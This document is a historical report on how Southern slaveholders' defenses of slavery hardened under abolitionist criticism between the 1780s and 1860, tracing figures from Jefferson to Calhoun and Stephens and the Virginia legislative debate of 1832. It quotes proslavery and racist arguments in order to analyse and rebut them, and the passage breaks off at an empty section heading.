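# When moral criticism hardens a ruling group's beliefs

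## What hardening under criticism means, and the case of the American South

The leading politicians of the American South commonly called slavery an evil in the 1780s, but their successors in the 1850s commonly called it a blessing. In between, a movement to abolish slavery grew up in the Northern states, and its members told slaveholders in sermons, newspapers and petitions that they were sinning. The Southern change is the best-known example of hardening under criticism, in which people who dominate others respond to moral criticism by defending their position more firmly.

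Slaveholders themselves made strong early statements against slavery. Thomas Jefferson had *Notes on the State of Virginia* printed in Paris in 1785. In Query 18, he described the dealings of master and slave as "the most unremitting despotism" on one side and degrading submission on the other. He hoped that total emancipation would come "with the consent of the masters, rather than by their extirpation." George Washington wrote to John Francis Mercer in September 1786 that he did not mean to buy another slave, and that it was "among my first wishes" to see the legislature adopt a plan for gradually abolishing slavery.

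Two generations later, Southern leaders described slavery differently. In *The Constitution and the Union*, a speech to the Senate on 7 March 1850, Daniel Webster listed words that Southern leaders had used for it in 1787, among them "blight," "scourge" and "curse." He had lately heard it called "a great religious, social, and moral blessing." Senator Albert Gallatin Brown of Mississippi called it "a blessing to the slave and a blessing to the master." Charles Sumner quoted this line and others like it in *The Barbarism of Slavery* (1860) to shame the men who had said them. After seven Southern states had left the Union, their new vice president, Alexander Stephens, said in his *Cornerstone Address* of 21 March 1861 that the founders had thought slavery "wrong in principle, socially, morally and politically," and that the Confederacy rested on exactly the opposite idea.

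Webster was pleading for the Union and Stephens was celebrating its breakup, yet they gave the same account of what the founders thought, which is some reason to believe it. The account still needs two qualifications. First, Webster said that the objection of 1787 was mostly political: slavery weakened society and made labor less productive, and few people attacked it as cruel. Second, the Southerners usually quoted from the 1780s (Jefferson, Washington, James Madison, George Mason) were Virginians, while many of the most outspoken later Southerners came from South Carolina and Mississippi. So part of the contrast is a change in who spoke for the South. But views also changed within one Virginia family. George Mason condemned slavery at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, and his grandson James Mason, whom Webster singled out from the Senate floor, drafted the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850.

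### Belief, doctrine and enforcement

Hardening means that a criticized group justifies its conduct more firmly, enforces it more strictly, or tolerates less doubt about it. This report concerns dominant groups, which hold power over another group and benefit from it. Such a group can harden in what its members privately believe, in the doctrine its spokesmen profess in public, or in enforcement, meaning the laws and penalties its governments use to hold the subject group down and keep doubters quiet.

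Any one of these can occur without the others, as a letter from George Washington to Robert Morris in April 1786 shows. Washington complained about a society of Quakers in Philadelphia that had tried to free a visiting Virginian's slave, and he warned that slaveholders would stay away from the city if nobody discouraged the Quakers. In the same letter he insisted that no man living wished more sincerely for a plan of abolition. He privately believed that slavery should end, yet he defended the slaveholder's property against people who were trying to end it.

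Public doctrine is just as poor a guide to belief. The most famous statement of the later Southern view came from John C. Calhoun, senator from South Carolina, who told the Senate in February 1837 that slavery was "instead of an evil, a good—a positive good." In *Speech on Abolition Petitions*, he also argued against conceding anything to the petitioners, because each concession would bring another demand and even an unquestionable right becomes doubtful once its holders agree to argue about it. This reasoning gave him a motive to stop calling slavery an evil, whether or not he still thought it was one. The speech is therefore strong evidence of what Southern leaders were prepared to say, but weaker evidence of what Calhoun believed, and weaker still of what farmers who never spoke publicly believed.

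Some people at the time did say that beliefs had changed. A speaker in a July 1856 newspaper, preserved in the Georgia Historic Newspapers archive, thought the South honored God more than it had twenty-five years earlier. He credited this mostly to the agitation over slavery, and said Southerners had come to believe, rightly in his view, that the relation of master and slave is not a sin. But he too was arguing a case in public.

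Enforcement leaves the clearest record of hardening. *Slavery*, a chapter by Engerman, Sutch and Wright in a standard collection of American historical statistics, traces the rules on manumission, the freeing of slaves by their owners. Between 1790 and 1810 the number of free black people in Virginia rose from 12,866 to 30,570. But within five years of Nat Turner's 1831 slave revolt in Virginia, nearly all the Southern states forbade owners to free slaves without the approval of a court or legislature. By the 1850s Texas, Mississippi and Georgia barred manumission altogether. In 1860 the census counted 3,018 manumissions in an enslaved population of about four million. The rules had clearly hardened, but a legislator who feared another revolt could have voted for every one of these laws while still thinking slavery a curse, so his votes are weak evidence of his moral beliefs.

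Hardening also differs from persistence. A planter who deplored slavery in 1786 and kept both his slaves and his opinion until he died did not harden. Criticism failed to move him, as often happens. To show hardening, a historian needs to compare the same belief, doctrine or law at two dates and find the later version further from reform. Showing that criticism caused the change is harder, because cotton prices and the fear of revolt were changing in the same years.

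### The terms of the argument

The older Southern position was the necessary-evil defense, which held that slavery was wrong or regrettable but that nobody could safely end it yet. People who took this position accepted the moral criticism but disputed when slavery should end. The positive-good defense rejected the criticism entirely, holding that slavery benefited both enslaver and enslaved and that the South should keep it permanently.

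Calhoun's speech contains both views within a few lines. He said that slavery, good or bad, was so interwoven with Southern society that to destroy it would be to destroy Southerners as a people. Someone who considered slavery a necessary evil could have said the same. Calhoun then warned his listeners not to take this as an admission that slavery was evil, and called it a good.

The abolitionists who became prominent in 1831 were immediatists, who demanded that emancipation begin at once and without deporting the freed. Earlier critics had often been gradualists who, like Washington, wanted slavery abolished by "slow, sure" degrees. Because gradualists accepted delay, a slaveholder could agree with them that slavery was wrong and still keep his slaves. Immediatists rejected the delay that had let him make this concession.

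Two terms from psychology describe what might happen in such a man's mind. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's conduct, as when someone thinks slavery is despotism and lives off it. Rationalization is finding reasons for conduct that one has already chosen on other grounds. A slaveholder who felt the discomfort could relieve it by freeing his slaves, but he would lose far less money by finding a reason why keeping them was right.

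### A short chronology

- 1775–1783: The American Revolution. Vermont prohibits slavery in 1777, and other Northern states follow, most of them gradually. Some owners in Virginia and Maryland free their slaves.
- 1793: Eli Whitney invents a gin for cleaning cotton, which made the labor hundreds of times more efficient according to Project Gutenberg's *American Eloquence, Volume II*. Webster put cotton exports at forty or fifty thousand dollars a year at most in 1790 and 1791, and at perhaps a hundred million in a good year by 1850.
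- 1808: A federal ban on importing slaves takes effect.
- January 1831: William Lloyd Garrison founds *The Liberator*, a Boston newspaper that demands immediate emancipation.
- August 1831: Nat Turner leads his revolt in Southampton County, Virginia. The rebels kill more than fifty white people.
- Winter of 1831–32: The Virginia legislature debates gradual emancipation and does not adopt it.
- Summer of 1835: Abolitionists mail antislavery papers in bulk to Southern addresses.
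- February 1837: Calhoun gives his "positive good" speech. Others had made the claim before him.
- December 1860: South Carolina secedes after Abraham Lincoln's election as president. Ten more states follow by June 1861.

Garrison's newspaper and Turner's revolt came less than eight months apart, while cotton was spreading across the Deep South. The Bill of Rights Institute's edition of Calhoun's *Slavery as a Positive Good* treats the new defense of slavery as a response to all three, and their effects are hard to separate.

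### Who held slaves

The founders were calm about slavery partly because they expected it to end. Webster recalled that people in 1787 generally believed that if imports of enslaved people stopped, the white population would grow faster than the black and slavery would gradually die out. They were right about the proportions, as enslaved people fell from about 18 percent of the American population in 1790 to under 13 percent in 1860. But the number of enslaved people kept growing, by more than 2 percent a year in the half-century before the war, almost entirely through births.

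| Year | Enslaved people in the United States | Share of Southern white families holding slaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 697,681 | not given |
| 1830 | 2,009,043 | 36% |
| 1850 | 3,204,313 | 31% |
| 1860 | 3,953,760 | about 25% |

The enslaved population was growing while the share of white families who owned slaves was shrinking. The population counts come from the U.S. Census Bureau (2002), in *United States – Race and Hispanic Origin*, and the family shares from Macmillan's *Planters, Smallholding Yeomen, and Tenants*, a textbook chapter.

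Estimates of that share vary. *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States*, also working from the 1860 census, puts it at almost a third of Southern families, and at nearly half in Mississippi and South Carolina. The difference probably depends on which states are counted as Southern. Snopes' *Did Only 1.4 Percent of White Americans Own Slaves in 1860?* (2019) looked into the origin of a much lower figure that also circulates. That figure, 1.4 percent, is the 393,975 slaveholders in the census divided by the free population of the entire country, which counts everyone in the free states and every slaveholder's wife and children as people without slaves.

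*An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census* (Chiswick and Robinson, 2025) shows that slaveholding looks much more common when measured by household than by individual. In a one-in-a-hundred sample that links free and enslaved people, only 4.7 percent of free Southerners were recorded as slaveholders, but 26.6 percent lived in a household with one. Census takers recorded whoever had the slaves in his family or on his plantation, so some of these "slaveholders" were renting slaves rather than owning them. About nine in ten slaveholders were men. Most were farmers, though some were physicians, lawyers and clergymen. Just over half held five people or fewer, and fewer than one in a hundred held more than a hundred.

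Most white Southerners owned no slaves, and most slaveholders owned few. But slaveholders made up more than half of the legislature in twelve of the fourteen states listed in a table that Macmillan adapted from the historian Ralph Wooster's work on the 1850s, including 81.7 percent in South Carolina and 67.3 percent in Virginia. When historians say that "the South" hardened, they are mostly describing the speeches and laws of this slaveholding class. The views of the three-quarters of white families who owned no slaves are much harder to recover.

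A stake is what a person or group would lose in wealth, safety or status if the criticized practice ended, and the lawmakers had a large stake in slavery. Chiswick and Robinson cite an estimate that the enslaved population had a market value of $3.1 to $3.6 billion on the eve of the war. A prime field hand then sold for about $1,500 in New Orleans, according to Engerman and colleagues' price records. Wealth also brought status. Senator Brown was the child of South Carolina hog farmers, according to the introduction to his *Speech of Mississippi Senator A.G. Brown, at Hazlehurst, September 11, 1858*. His father moved the family to Mississippi in 1823 and within nine years had 1,600 acres and 23 slaves. Calhoun expressed a fear for safety when he told the Senate that ending slavery would drench the country in blood, and Jefferson's word "extirpation" points to the same fear.

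Rulers who benefit from domination may respond to criticism by reforming or by rationalizing. Reform was possible in the Northern states, where slavery was a smaller part of the economy, but it was slow. New York did not pass a gradual emancipation law until 1799, and New Jersey did not pass one until 1804. Jefferson had considered both possibilities for the South by the summer of 1785. In his book *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he hoped that the masters would consent to emancipation. But in a letter that June to the French general Chastellux, he worried that his criticisms "might produce an irritation" and turn Virginians against it. The letter appears in a history of the book, also titled *Notes on the State of Virginia*, by Monticello, the museum at his estate. Jefferson gave copies of his book only to a few people he trusted, and wrote in each one a request not to publish it.

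## How the defense of slavery grew from excuse to doctrine

Jefferson thought slavery was wrong, but he did not think freed slaves could stay in Virginia. In Query XIV of *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he argued that white prejudice and Black people's "ten thousand recollections" of what whites had done to them would split the state into warring parties, and that the two races would probably fight until one had wiped out the other. He described a plan for a law that would free all slaves born after it passed, train them at public expense until the women were eighteen and the men twenty-one, and then send them to a colony with tools, livestock and weapons. Ships would bring an equal number of white settlers to replace them. He also argued at length that Black people were inferior in reason and imagination, though he offered this "as a suspicion only."

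Jefferson held much the same view at seventy-seven. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Holmes* (1820), he wrote that he would give up the property without "a second thought" if emancipation could be joined to "expatriation." As things stood, he wrote, white Southerners had "the wolf by the ear" and could neither hold him nor safely let him go. Congress had just fought over whether to restrict slavery in Missouri, and Jefferson opposed the restriction, arguing that spreading the slaves over more territory would make them happier and easier to free later. So even someone who sincerely regretted slavery could use the necessary-evil defense to oppose an actual limit on it.

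Jefferson's defense depended on the condition that freed people leave. A Virginian who stopped believing the state could ship them all overseas had to choose between freeing them and letting them stay, or keeping slavery indefinitely.

### The Virginia debate and Dew's *Review*

*Can These Be The Sons of Their Fathers* (1997), a Virginia Tech thesis, traces how the legislature's debate of 1831–32 forced that choice on slaveholders. Antislavery delegates first offered a plan that took account of owners' property rights. When other delegates dismissed it as impractical, some emancipationists turned to eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public purposes without the owner's consent. They argued that slavery endangered the public, so the state could confiscate the slaves. A slaveholder who still admitted that slavery was an evil was now conceding his opponents' main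 premise.

In December 1831 John Thompson Brown, the delegate for Petersburg, called slavery perhaps the greatest evil "that an angry Providence could inflict on a sinning people." On 18 January 1832 he told the House of Delegates that slavery in Virginia was neither "criminal or immoral," that Jesus had not condemned it, and that slaves lived better than four-fifths of humanity. He also put the cost of buying and removing every slave in the state at $115 million, when Virginia's annual budget was $450,000. The thesis's chapter *Toward a Positive Good* presents his speech as typical of the shift. It also describes a public letter from that February in which the lawyer Benjamin Watkins Leigh scolded his own side for exaggerating slavery's evil. Brown's private opinion may not have changed so much in a month, but he was clearly willing to concede less in public, where opposition from white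 Virginians in the western counties had made concessions risky.

Thomas Roderick Dew, a young professor at the College of William and Mary, wrote the best-known commentary on the debate. He too had condemned slavery shortly before. *Citadel of Southernism*, a chapter on the college in these years, quotes an unsigned article of early 1832 in which he called it a "most dreadful curse." A few months later he was writing his *Review* of the debate. In it he accepted Jefferson's condition that abolition required removal, which he said everyone agreed on. He argued that Virginia could not meet this condition because taking slaves without payment was unthinkable and the state could not afford to pay for them and ship them away.

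He also answered the moral charges one at a time, in passages that the Nat Turner Project reprints in *Commentary on Debate*. To the charge of sin, he replied that others were guilty of introducing slavery, and that ending it would be a sin if doing so would hurt both masters and slaves more than keeping it. He granted that slavery was against the spirit of Christianity, but denied that anything in the Bible required a master to free his slaves.

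Dew then quoted Jefferson's claim that the children of slaveholders learn tyranny by watching their parents. He answered that a child also sees his father being kind and learns generosity. He said the cruelest masters were people new to slavery, such as Northern men who had married Southern heiresses. Other critics thought slavery unsuited to a republic. Dew pointed to Greece and Rome, and argued that because Black people did the menial work, white men of every occupation could treat one another as equals. He answered fears of revolt by saying that slaves generally loved their masters, and that no "merrier being" existed on earth than the American slave.

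Scholars once treated the *Review* as the first work of the new proslavery school, but later ones have seen it as the culmination of the older, more apologetic phase (Loveland and Crowther, *Southerners and Proslavery Arguments*, 2023). The later reading has good support in the text. Dew repeatedly called slavery an evil. He wrote that the time for emancipation had not come "and perhaps it never will," which leaves the question barely open. He proposed building canals and railroads, which he expected to draw in white settlers until Virginia had few slaves left. A VQR review of Alison Freehling's book on the debate quotes his opinion that Virginia and Maryland were "too far north for slave labor."

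The earlier reading has more to do with how people used the book. *The Ideology of Slavery*, Drew Gilpin Faust's anthology, calls it an overture to three decades of proslavery writing, and the historian Eugene Genovese thought it gave Southern intellectuals a bridge from Jefferson's world to that of the extremists of the 1850s. Both views are partly right. Dew was still making the older argument about what Virginia should do, since he expected slavery to fade and wanted nobody to hurry it, but he was already making the newer argument about what slavery was like for the slaves. He thought they were the merriest people on earth, which left him little to regret about slavery. Later writers took up this cheerful picture but not what he wrote about canals.

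### Calhoun's case in 1837

Calhoun opened his speech of 6 February 1837 by having two abolitionist petitions read aloud, and complained that they called slavery "sinful and odious." He urged the Senate to refuse such petitions and also tried to show that the charge was false. The full text, *Senator John C. Calhoun speaks of slavery as "a positive good"*, contains several arguments of uneven quality.

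He first argued that Africans had arrived in a "savage" condition and that slavery had civilized them within a few generations. He called this, together with their rapid growth in numbers, "conclusive proof" that they were generally happy. It proves very little, because poor and oppressed populations often grow quickly. A slaveholder also had his own reason to welcome births, since each child added to his property.

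Calhoun claimed that in every wealthy and civilized society, one part of the community had lived on the labor of another. Some societies did this by brute force, he argued, and others by clever taxes and finance. He said the Southern way was direct and left the laborer an unusually large share. He asked the Senate to compare an old or sick slave, among family and friends and under a kind master's care, with a pauper in a European poorhouse.

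Abolitionists said that slaveholders lived on what they took from others, and Calhoun replied that rich people everywhere did the same. Even if he was right, this shows only that slavery was not the only system in which the rich did so. To call slavery good, he also had to claim that slaves were treated better than free laborers. He chose favorable cases to support this, comparing a slave who had a kind master with some of the most wretched free people in Europe. He never compared an ordinary slave with an ordinary free laborer, and he left out whippings and slave auctions.

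Calhoun's political argument was more original. He said that labor and capital come into conflict in every advanced society, but that the South escaped this conflict. In his view, this explained why Southern politics were quieter than the North's and made slavery the best foundation for free institutions. Presumably he reasoned that laborers owned by capitalists cannot strike or vote. He predicted that the next generation would "fully test" his claim, provided that outsiders did not interfere. Twenty-four years later the slave states were at war with the rest of the Union. A defender could still blame outside interference, but that condition protects the prediction from almost any outcome. Near the end of the speech, Calhoun also said that the slaveholding states were surrounded by "imminent perils," which seems inconsistent with his praise of their stability.

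He also responded to the charge that slavery made the South backward. He admitted that the South was poorer than the North, but blamed this mainly on the federal government, which he said taxed the region heavily and spent little there.

Calhoun warned that ending slavery would mean "extirpating one or the other of the races," which is almost exactly what Jefferson feared, and he pointed to the British West Indies as an example of what white people could expect. He repeated Jefferson's reason for delaying emancipation without Jefferson's admission that slavery was wrong.

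### Scripture against the charge of sin

Immediatists drew much of their support from radical Northern churches, and their central charge was that slaveholding was a sin. Southern ministers were the natural people to answer it. John Patrick Daly, in *Proslavery Writing*, says that religious publications outsold all other kinds of proslavery work and that ministers were more likely to hold slaves than members of any other profession. Many of the ministers who wrote these works were therefore defending their own slaveholding.

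Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Culpeper County, Virginia, wrote the best seller among them, *A Brief Examination of Scripture Testimony on the Institution of Slavery* (1841). He argued that God had sanctioned slavery in the age of the patriarchs, that Jesus had recognized it as lawful, and that it was "full of mercy." Daly lists the passages that Stringfellow and other ministers relied on. God blessed Abraham, who held slaves. Leviticus 25 allows the Israelites to hold foreigners in perpetual bondage. Jesus praised the faith of a centurion who owned a slave, and did not criticize him for it. Ministers gave the most weight to Paul, who sent a runaway slave back to his master with the letter to Philemon. They found this letter especially useful once Northerners began resisting the Fugitive Slave Law.

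Dew had conceded that slavery was against the spirit of Christianity, but Stringfellow rejected that view. A literal reading of the Bible gave him considerable support, because the passages he cited take slavery for granted. Abolitionists had to answer them from broader principles, such as loving one's neighbor.

But the passages don't mention Africans. If Paul's letters permit slavery, they permit the enslavement of white people too, a conclusion that few white Southern congregations would have welcomed. To justify enslaving Africans in particular, many ministers cited Genesis 9, where Noah curses his grandson Canaan to be a slave, and took Africans to be the descendants of Canaan's father, Ham. The chapter doesn't mention Africans or skin color either, and Daly classes the story among myths that are not in the literal word of scripture. People who prided themselves on reading the Bible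 literally had to add to it to justify the slavery they practiced.

Ministers had made this kind of case before Garrison. Richard Furman, a South Carolina Baptist, published a scriptural defense in 1823, after the authorities in Charleston uncovered a plot for a slave revolt. The historian Larry Tise has shown that many of the other arguments were also old. Loveland and Crowther think the main change after 1830 was in tone, as writers who had once tolerated slavery began to praise it.

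### Harper against natural rights

Abolitionists could also quote the Declaration of Independence. William Harper, a South Carolina judge, answered them in his *Memoir on Slavery*, which he read to a learned society in Columbia in 1837. An 1853 collection, *The Pro-Slavery Argument*, reprints it alongside essays by Hammond, Dew and the novelist William Gilmore Simms.

Harper thought it closer to the truth to say that nobody was ever born free and no two people were ever born equal. Infants depend on others for everything, and adults differ endlessly in wealth, strength and knowledge. He anticipated the reply that the Declaration describes how things ought to be. Society, he answered, denied political rights to women and eighteen-year-olds, however able they were, and he thought no sensible person complained. He concluded that such rights come from convention and depend on what the safety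 of society requires. Governments also imprison and execute people, in his view to protect society rather than to punish guilt. He argued that if freeing people with black skin would be dangerous, society could deny them and their descendants civil rights on the same grounds.

Harper's examples are too unlike slavery to justify it. An eighteen-year-old grows up, and a convict has usually committed a crime, whereas an enslaved person could be owned from birth, along with her children. The comparison with women worked only on readers who already agreed that women should not vote, and Harper dismissed everyone else as wanting to "desecrate" women. Without these examples, his argument rests on the claim that emancipation would be dangerous, which Jefferson had already made while calling slavery unjust.

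Harper also answered the charge of backwardness. He credited Dew with showing that slavery was a principal cause of civilization, but himself called it "the sole cause." He reasoned that people dislike work and do no more than they must to stay alive, so only force can train them to labor steadily. In his view, only someone who commands another person's labor can begin to accumulate property and plan ahead. He said that every civilized society in history had developed this way, and challenged critics to name the stage of progress at which slavery stops being necessary and becomes a crime. He seems to have thought they couldn't answer, though most Northern states had by then abolished slavery or were well on the way, and had remained civilized.

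He was franker than most about why he was writing. He said that slaveholders should repent if they were tyrants, and otherwise should "fortify" their hearts to defend their institutions. But he did not claim that slavery was free of evil. He wrote that to say an institution contains evil "is only to say that it is human," a claim that people who defended slavery as a necessary evil could also have accepted.

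### The arguments of the 1850s

Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told the Senate in 1858 that every society needs a class to do its drudgery, so that another class can lead "progress, civilization and refinement." He called the laboring class a mudsill, after the lowest timber of a building, and said the South had found a race suited to the work. Calhoun had already claimed that all wealthy societies live on others' labor. Hammond added that this arrangement made their culture possible, so by his reasoning a critic who attacked it was attacking civilization.

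George Fitzhugh, a Virginia writer, defended slavery by attacking the critics' own society. As Loveland and Crowther summarize *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857), he argued that free labor produced class war in the North, where factory owners discarded workers they no longer needed, while a Southern master had a duty to look after his slaves for life. He warned that the North faced chaos unless it brought its immigrant workers under a kind of slavery too. His attack on factory conditions had some force, since many workers did live badly, but his remedy assumed that workers could be protected from careless employers only by being owned.

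Josiah Nott, a physician in Mobile, Alabama, tried to settle the question of rights with biology. In *Types of Mankind* (1854), he argued that Africans came from a separate creation, which would mean that "all men" in the Declaration of Independence need not include them.

When Alexander Stephens gave his Cornerstone Address in March 1861, he was speaking for a new government, so he no longer needed to explain the Declaration away. He said that Jefferson and the other founders had condemned slavery because they assumed that the races were equal. "This was an error," he said. He claimed instead that Black people were not equal to white people and that slavery was their natural condition. He even conceded that the abolitionists' conclusions would be just if the races were equal.

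Alexander Stephens, the Confederate vice president, was wrong to claim that Jefferson had assumed the races were equal. Jefferson suspected that Black people were inferior and condemned slavery anyway. His position also shows the flaw in Stephens's reasoning, since being more gifted than someone does not give a person the right to own them. Jefferson had offered the idea of Black inferiority with "great diffidence," but by 1861 Stephens was treating it as the founding truth of his new country.

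The table sets the main charges beside an older reply, which usually conceded something, and the later doctrine.

| Charge | Older reply | Later doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery is a sin | Others brought it here, and ending it now would do more harm (Dew) | God approved it and Jesus accepted it (Stringfellow) |
| Slavery is cruel | Many masters are kind, and it is in their interest to be (Dew) | Slaves are better off than European paupers (Calhoun) or Northern factory hands (Fitzhugh) |
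| Slavery violates natural rights | Justice is on the slaves' side, but whites must protect themselves (Jefferson) | Nobody is born free or equal (Harper), and Black people are a separate creation (Nott) or naturally subordinate (Stephens) |
| Slavery makes the South backward | Canals and railroads will bring white settlers, and slavery will recede (Dew) | Slavery created civilization (Harper), frees a class to lead it (Hammond) and prevents class conflict (Calhoun) |

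### Where the arguments conflict

The biblical defense and Nott's race science cannot both be true. In Genesis, all people descend from Adam and, after the flood, from Noah. The curse on Canaan can apply to Africans only if they descend from Noah, which Nott denied. According to Daly, Nott's rejection of the Bible troubled other proslavery writers, but his white supremacy did not. In 1861 Stephens avoided choosing between the two arguments by saying that Black people were fit for slavery "by nature, or by the curse against Canaan."

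The economic arguments conflict as well. Dew, and later the essayist Louisa McCord, treated slavery as a natural product of the market, which governments should leave alone. Fitzhugh praised slavery because he believed it protected workers from the market. He also thought that some white workers needed masters, while Dew had boasted that slavery made all white men equal. Even within one pamphlet, Dew described slaves as loving and contented but predicted that they would bring on horrors if Virginia freed them and let them stay.

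Defenders of slavery also disagreed about its future. Daly writes that historians no longer accept the simple story that Southerners called slavery a necessary evil before 1831 and a positive good afterward. Most ministers and political economists defended slavery as the South practiced it, but readily admitted that it would, and even should, end someday. A smaller group, including the Presbyterian theologian James Henley Thornwell, wanted it to be permanent. Many writers therefore accepted the positive-good claim that slavery was beneficial, but not that it should last forever. Their moral judgment had hardened much more than their view of how long slavery should continue.

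These authors agreed on their conclusion and little else, but that inconsistency does not prove they were rationalizing. Any large political movement collects people with different reasons, and abolitionists also argued from scripture, natural rights and economics. Better evidence comes from individuals whose premises moved in the direction their conclusion required. Early in 1832 Dew wrote that the ancient Egyptians were Black, and that judging by those ages one would think Black people were the most intelligent of all. According to *Citadel of Southernism*, after he became famous as a defender of slavery he taught that the Egyptians were only "dark brown with curly hair," that Black people in Egypt had always been subjects and slaves, and that whites seemed to be the superior race. New reading might have changed his mind, but his new position also suited his defense of slavery better.

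### Racism as security and as self-respect

In *Reconstructing Racism*, the political scientists Grynaviski and Munger (2017) offer an explanation for both the variety of the arguments and their common direction. They claim that Southerners consciously devised racism, "though perhaps not intentionally," and that it came to serve two purposes.

Racism protected the value of slave property by making it legitimate to own Black people and treat them savagely. A buyer who paid $1,500 for a field hand was paying for decades of future work. He would have offered much less if he had expected the state to free the man in five years. In the Virginia debate, admitting that slavery was evil suddenly became a threat to ownership. The doctrine that Black people belonged in slavery by nature let slaveholders defend slavery without that admission, which made their property safer.

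The second purpose was moral. Owners wanted to explain to themselves and to outsiders how a good person could own slaves. Grynaviski and Munger describe two ways of doing this. An owner could regard slaves as less than fully human, like children who cannot care for themselves, and so see keeping them as a duty. Or he could regard them as nonhuman, like cattle or horses, and believe he owed them only feed and upkeep. Calhoun's description of a kind master nursing an old slave fits the first view, and Nott's theory of separate creation comes close to the second.

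The paper describes the two purposes as conflicting. Slavery depended on violence, so an owner needed nearly unlimited power over his slaves to protect his investment. To protect his good opinion of himself, he also needed to believe that he used this power for their benefit. Taking that belief seriously would have limited what he could do to them. He could keep both the power and the good opinion by moving between the two pictures.

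Slaveholders may have found a belief useful without holding it for that reason. Jefferson, for example, published his suspicion that Black people were inferior while he was still proposing emancipation. But the belief's usefulness helps explain why a tentative idea from the 1780s became dogma in a region where so many leading men owned slaves, and why writers who rejected Nott's account of human origins were comfortable with his conclusion about racial rank.

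Grynaviski and Munger see the case as evidence against the common assumption that criticism leads people to replace bad moral beliefs with better ones. Racism met a great deal of criticism and became more elaborate. After 1865 white Southerners had no slave property left to protect, yet the ideology persisted through Reconstruction and the Jim Crow segregation laws.

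## How open debate over slavery ended in the South

Public opinion can harden even if nobody changes his mind. In a hypothetical county of a hundred planters, sixty defend slavery and forty think it is wrong. Ten of the forty move to Ohio, twenty-five stop talking about it, and five keep speaking against it. The planters' children now hear sixty defenders and only five critics, and many of them will grow up agreeing with the defenders. Belief eventually changes, but only because a new generation has replaced the old one.

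Southerners who doubted slavery fell silent or left the South between about 1830 and 1860, some by choice and others because legislatures, churches, employers and mobs made it risky to speak. Yet in January 1832, people in Virginia, which had more slaves than any other state, were still debating abolition in public.

### The Virginia debate

After Nat Turner's revolt, Virginians sent their legislature petitions about slavery and about free Black people. Some delegates tried to keep a Quaker petition against slavery from going to the committee on the subject, but the House of Delegates voted 93 to 27 to refer it, according to the Grateful American Foundation. The committee was unlikely to recommend emancipation, since sixteen of its twenty-one members came from the slaveholding east. William Goode of Mecklenburg County still thought its work dangerous, and on 11 January he moved to take the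 subject away from it. He said that slaves were following the proceedings and could see that murder had frightened the legislature. He also feared that slave prices would fall, because owners who expected emancipation would hurry to sell, buyers would hold back, and other states might close their borders to Virginia's slaves.

Thomas Jefferson Randolph, the former president's grandson, replied with an amendment asking the committee to consider putting a plan of gradual emancipation to the voters. Under the plan, every child born to an enslaved woman on or after 4 July 1840 would become the property of the state, girls at eighteen and boys at twenty-one. The state would then hire them out until their earnings had paid for their removal from the United States. Nobody alive in 1832 would go free, and the state would not take over the first young men until July 1861.

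Randolph's plan covered only people still held in Virginia at the set age. An owner could sell a man of twenty to Mississippi and lose nothing. The plan might therefore have emptied Virginia of slaves while freeing relatively few of them.

In *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia*, Kuypers shows that both sides in the two-week debate called slavery an evil. Slavery's opponents mostly described the harm it did to white people. They said it wore out the soil, made white men ashamed of farm work and might bring another massacre. Henry Berry compared it to raising young tigers, which he said a legislature could surely stop even if it was profitable. Samuel Moore was one of the few who also argued that slaves had a natural right to liberty.

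The other side argued from property rights. James Gholson argued that the owner of an enslaved woman owned her future children, just as the owner of an orchard owns next year's fruit. James Bruce added that if masters had no right to unborn children, they had no right to the slaves they already held, because both claims rested on the same rule. His logic was good, but an abolitionist could use it too, since anyone who doubted that a baby could be born someone's property would also have to doubt the owner's title to its mother.

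William Brodnax, who chaired the committee and had led militia against Turner's rebels, called slavery a "transcendent evil." But he would accept emancipation only if freed people left at once, if the plan did not lower the value of slave property, and if every owner consented or received full payment. If no plan could meet these conditions, he said, he would "sit down in silent despair." He proposed shipping about six thousand Black people a year to Liberia, starting with those already free. This was roughly the number by which Virginia's Black population grew each year. He put the cost at thirty-three dollars per person, which a small tax could cover. Brodnax never came to approve of slavery, but his conditions were so strict that he could oppose almost any plan to end it.

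On 25 January the House refused, by 71 to 60, to postpone the matter indefinitely. It then voted 73 to 58 against William Ballard Preston's amendment, which declared it expedient to pass some law for the abolition of slavery. Kuypers treats this as a vote on Randolph's plan, but Preston's amendment mentioned no plan, and the legislature never voted directly on emancipation, as the VQR review points out. The House then adopted, by 65 to 58, a compromise by Archibald Bryce that put the removal of free Black people first and deferred any action on slaves until public opinion was clearer.

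Even in an open debate, delegates' speeches were an unreliable guide to their votes. The roll calls in the Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832* show that thirteen delegates refused to postpone the question and then voted against Preston. They included Berry and John Chandler. Chandler had told the House that the answer to whether slavery endangered white Virginians was written in blood on the floors of Southampton County.

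The division was mainly regional, with exceptions such as Randolph, who came from east of the Blue Ridge. Enslaved people made up less than 5 percent of the population west of the Great Valley but half of it in the eastern regions. The east had more seats than its white population justified, because its delegates to the constitutional convention of 1829–30 had set out to protect slave property. The historian Alison Freehling calculated that if the state had distributed seats by the white population of 1830, the antislavery side would have come within one vote of winning.

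Afterward the legislature tightened its control of Black Virginians and voted $18,000 a year to help free Black people emigrate to Africa, though few wanted to go. Eastern members also retaliated against the west. Governor John Floyd wrote in his diary in February 1832 that they had rejected a bill to lend money for improvements partly "in revenge for the debate."

Some slaveholders tried to punish the press as well. After Thomas Ritchie's *Richmond Enquirer* called for action against the evil of slavery, state senator Nathaniel Alexander canceled his subscription and advised his constituents to consider doing the same. Ritchie printed the cancellation and defended himself by appealing to conscience. Fourteen years later, his son, Thomas Ritchie Jr., killed rival editor John Hampden Pleasants in a duel after the *Enquirer* accused Pleasants of planning an antislavery newspaper.

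Open debate over slavery did not end all at once in Virginia. James McDowell, who had spoken for emancipation in 1832, became governor in the 1840s (Hicks 2010, *James McDowell and the Virginia Slavery Debate of 1831-1832*).

### The mails

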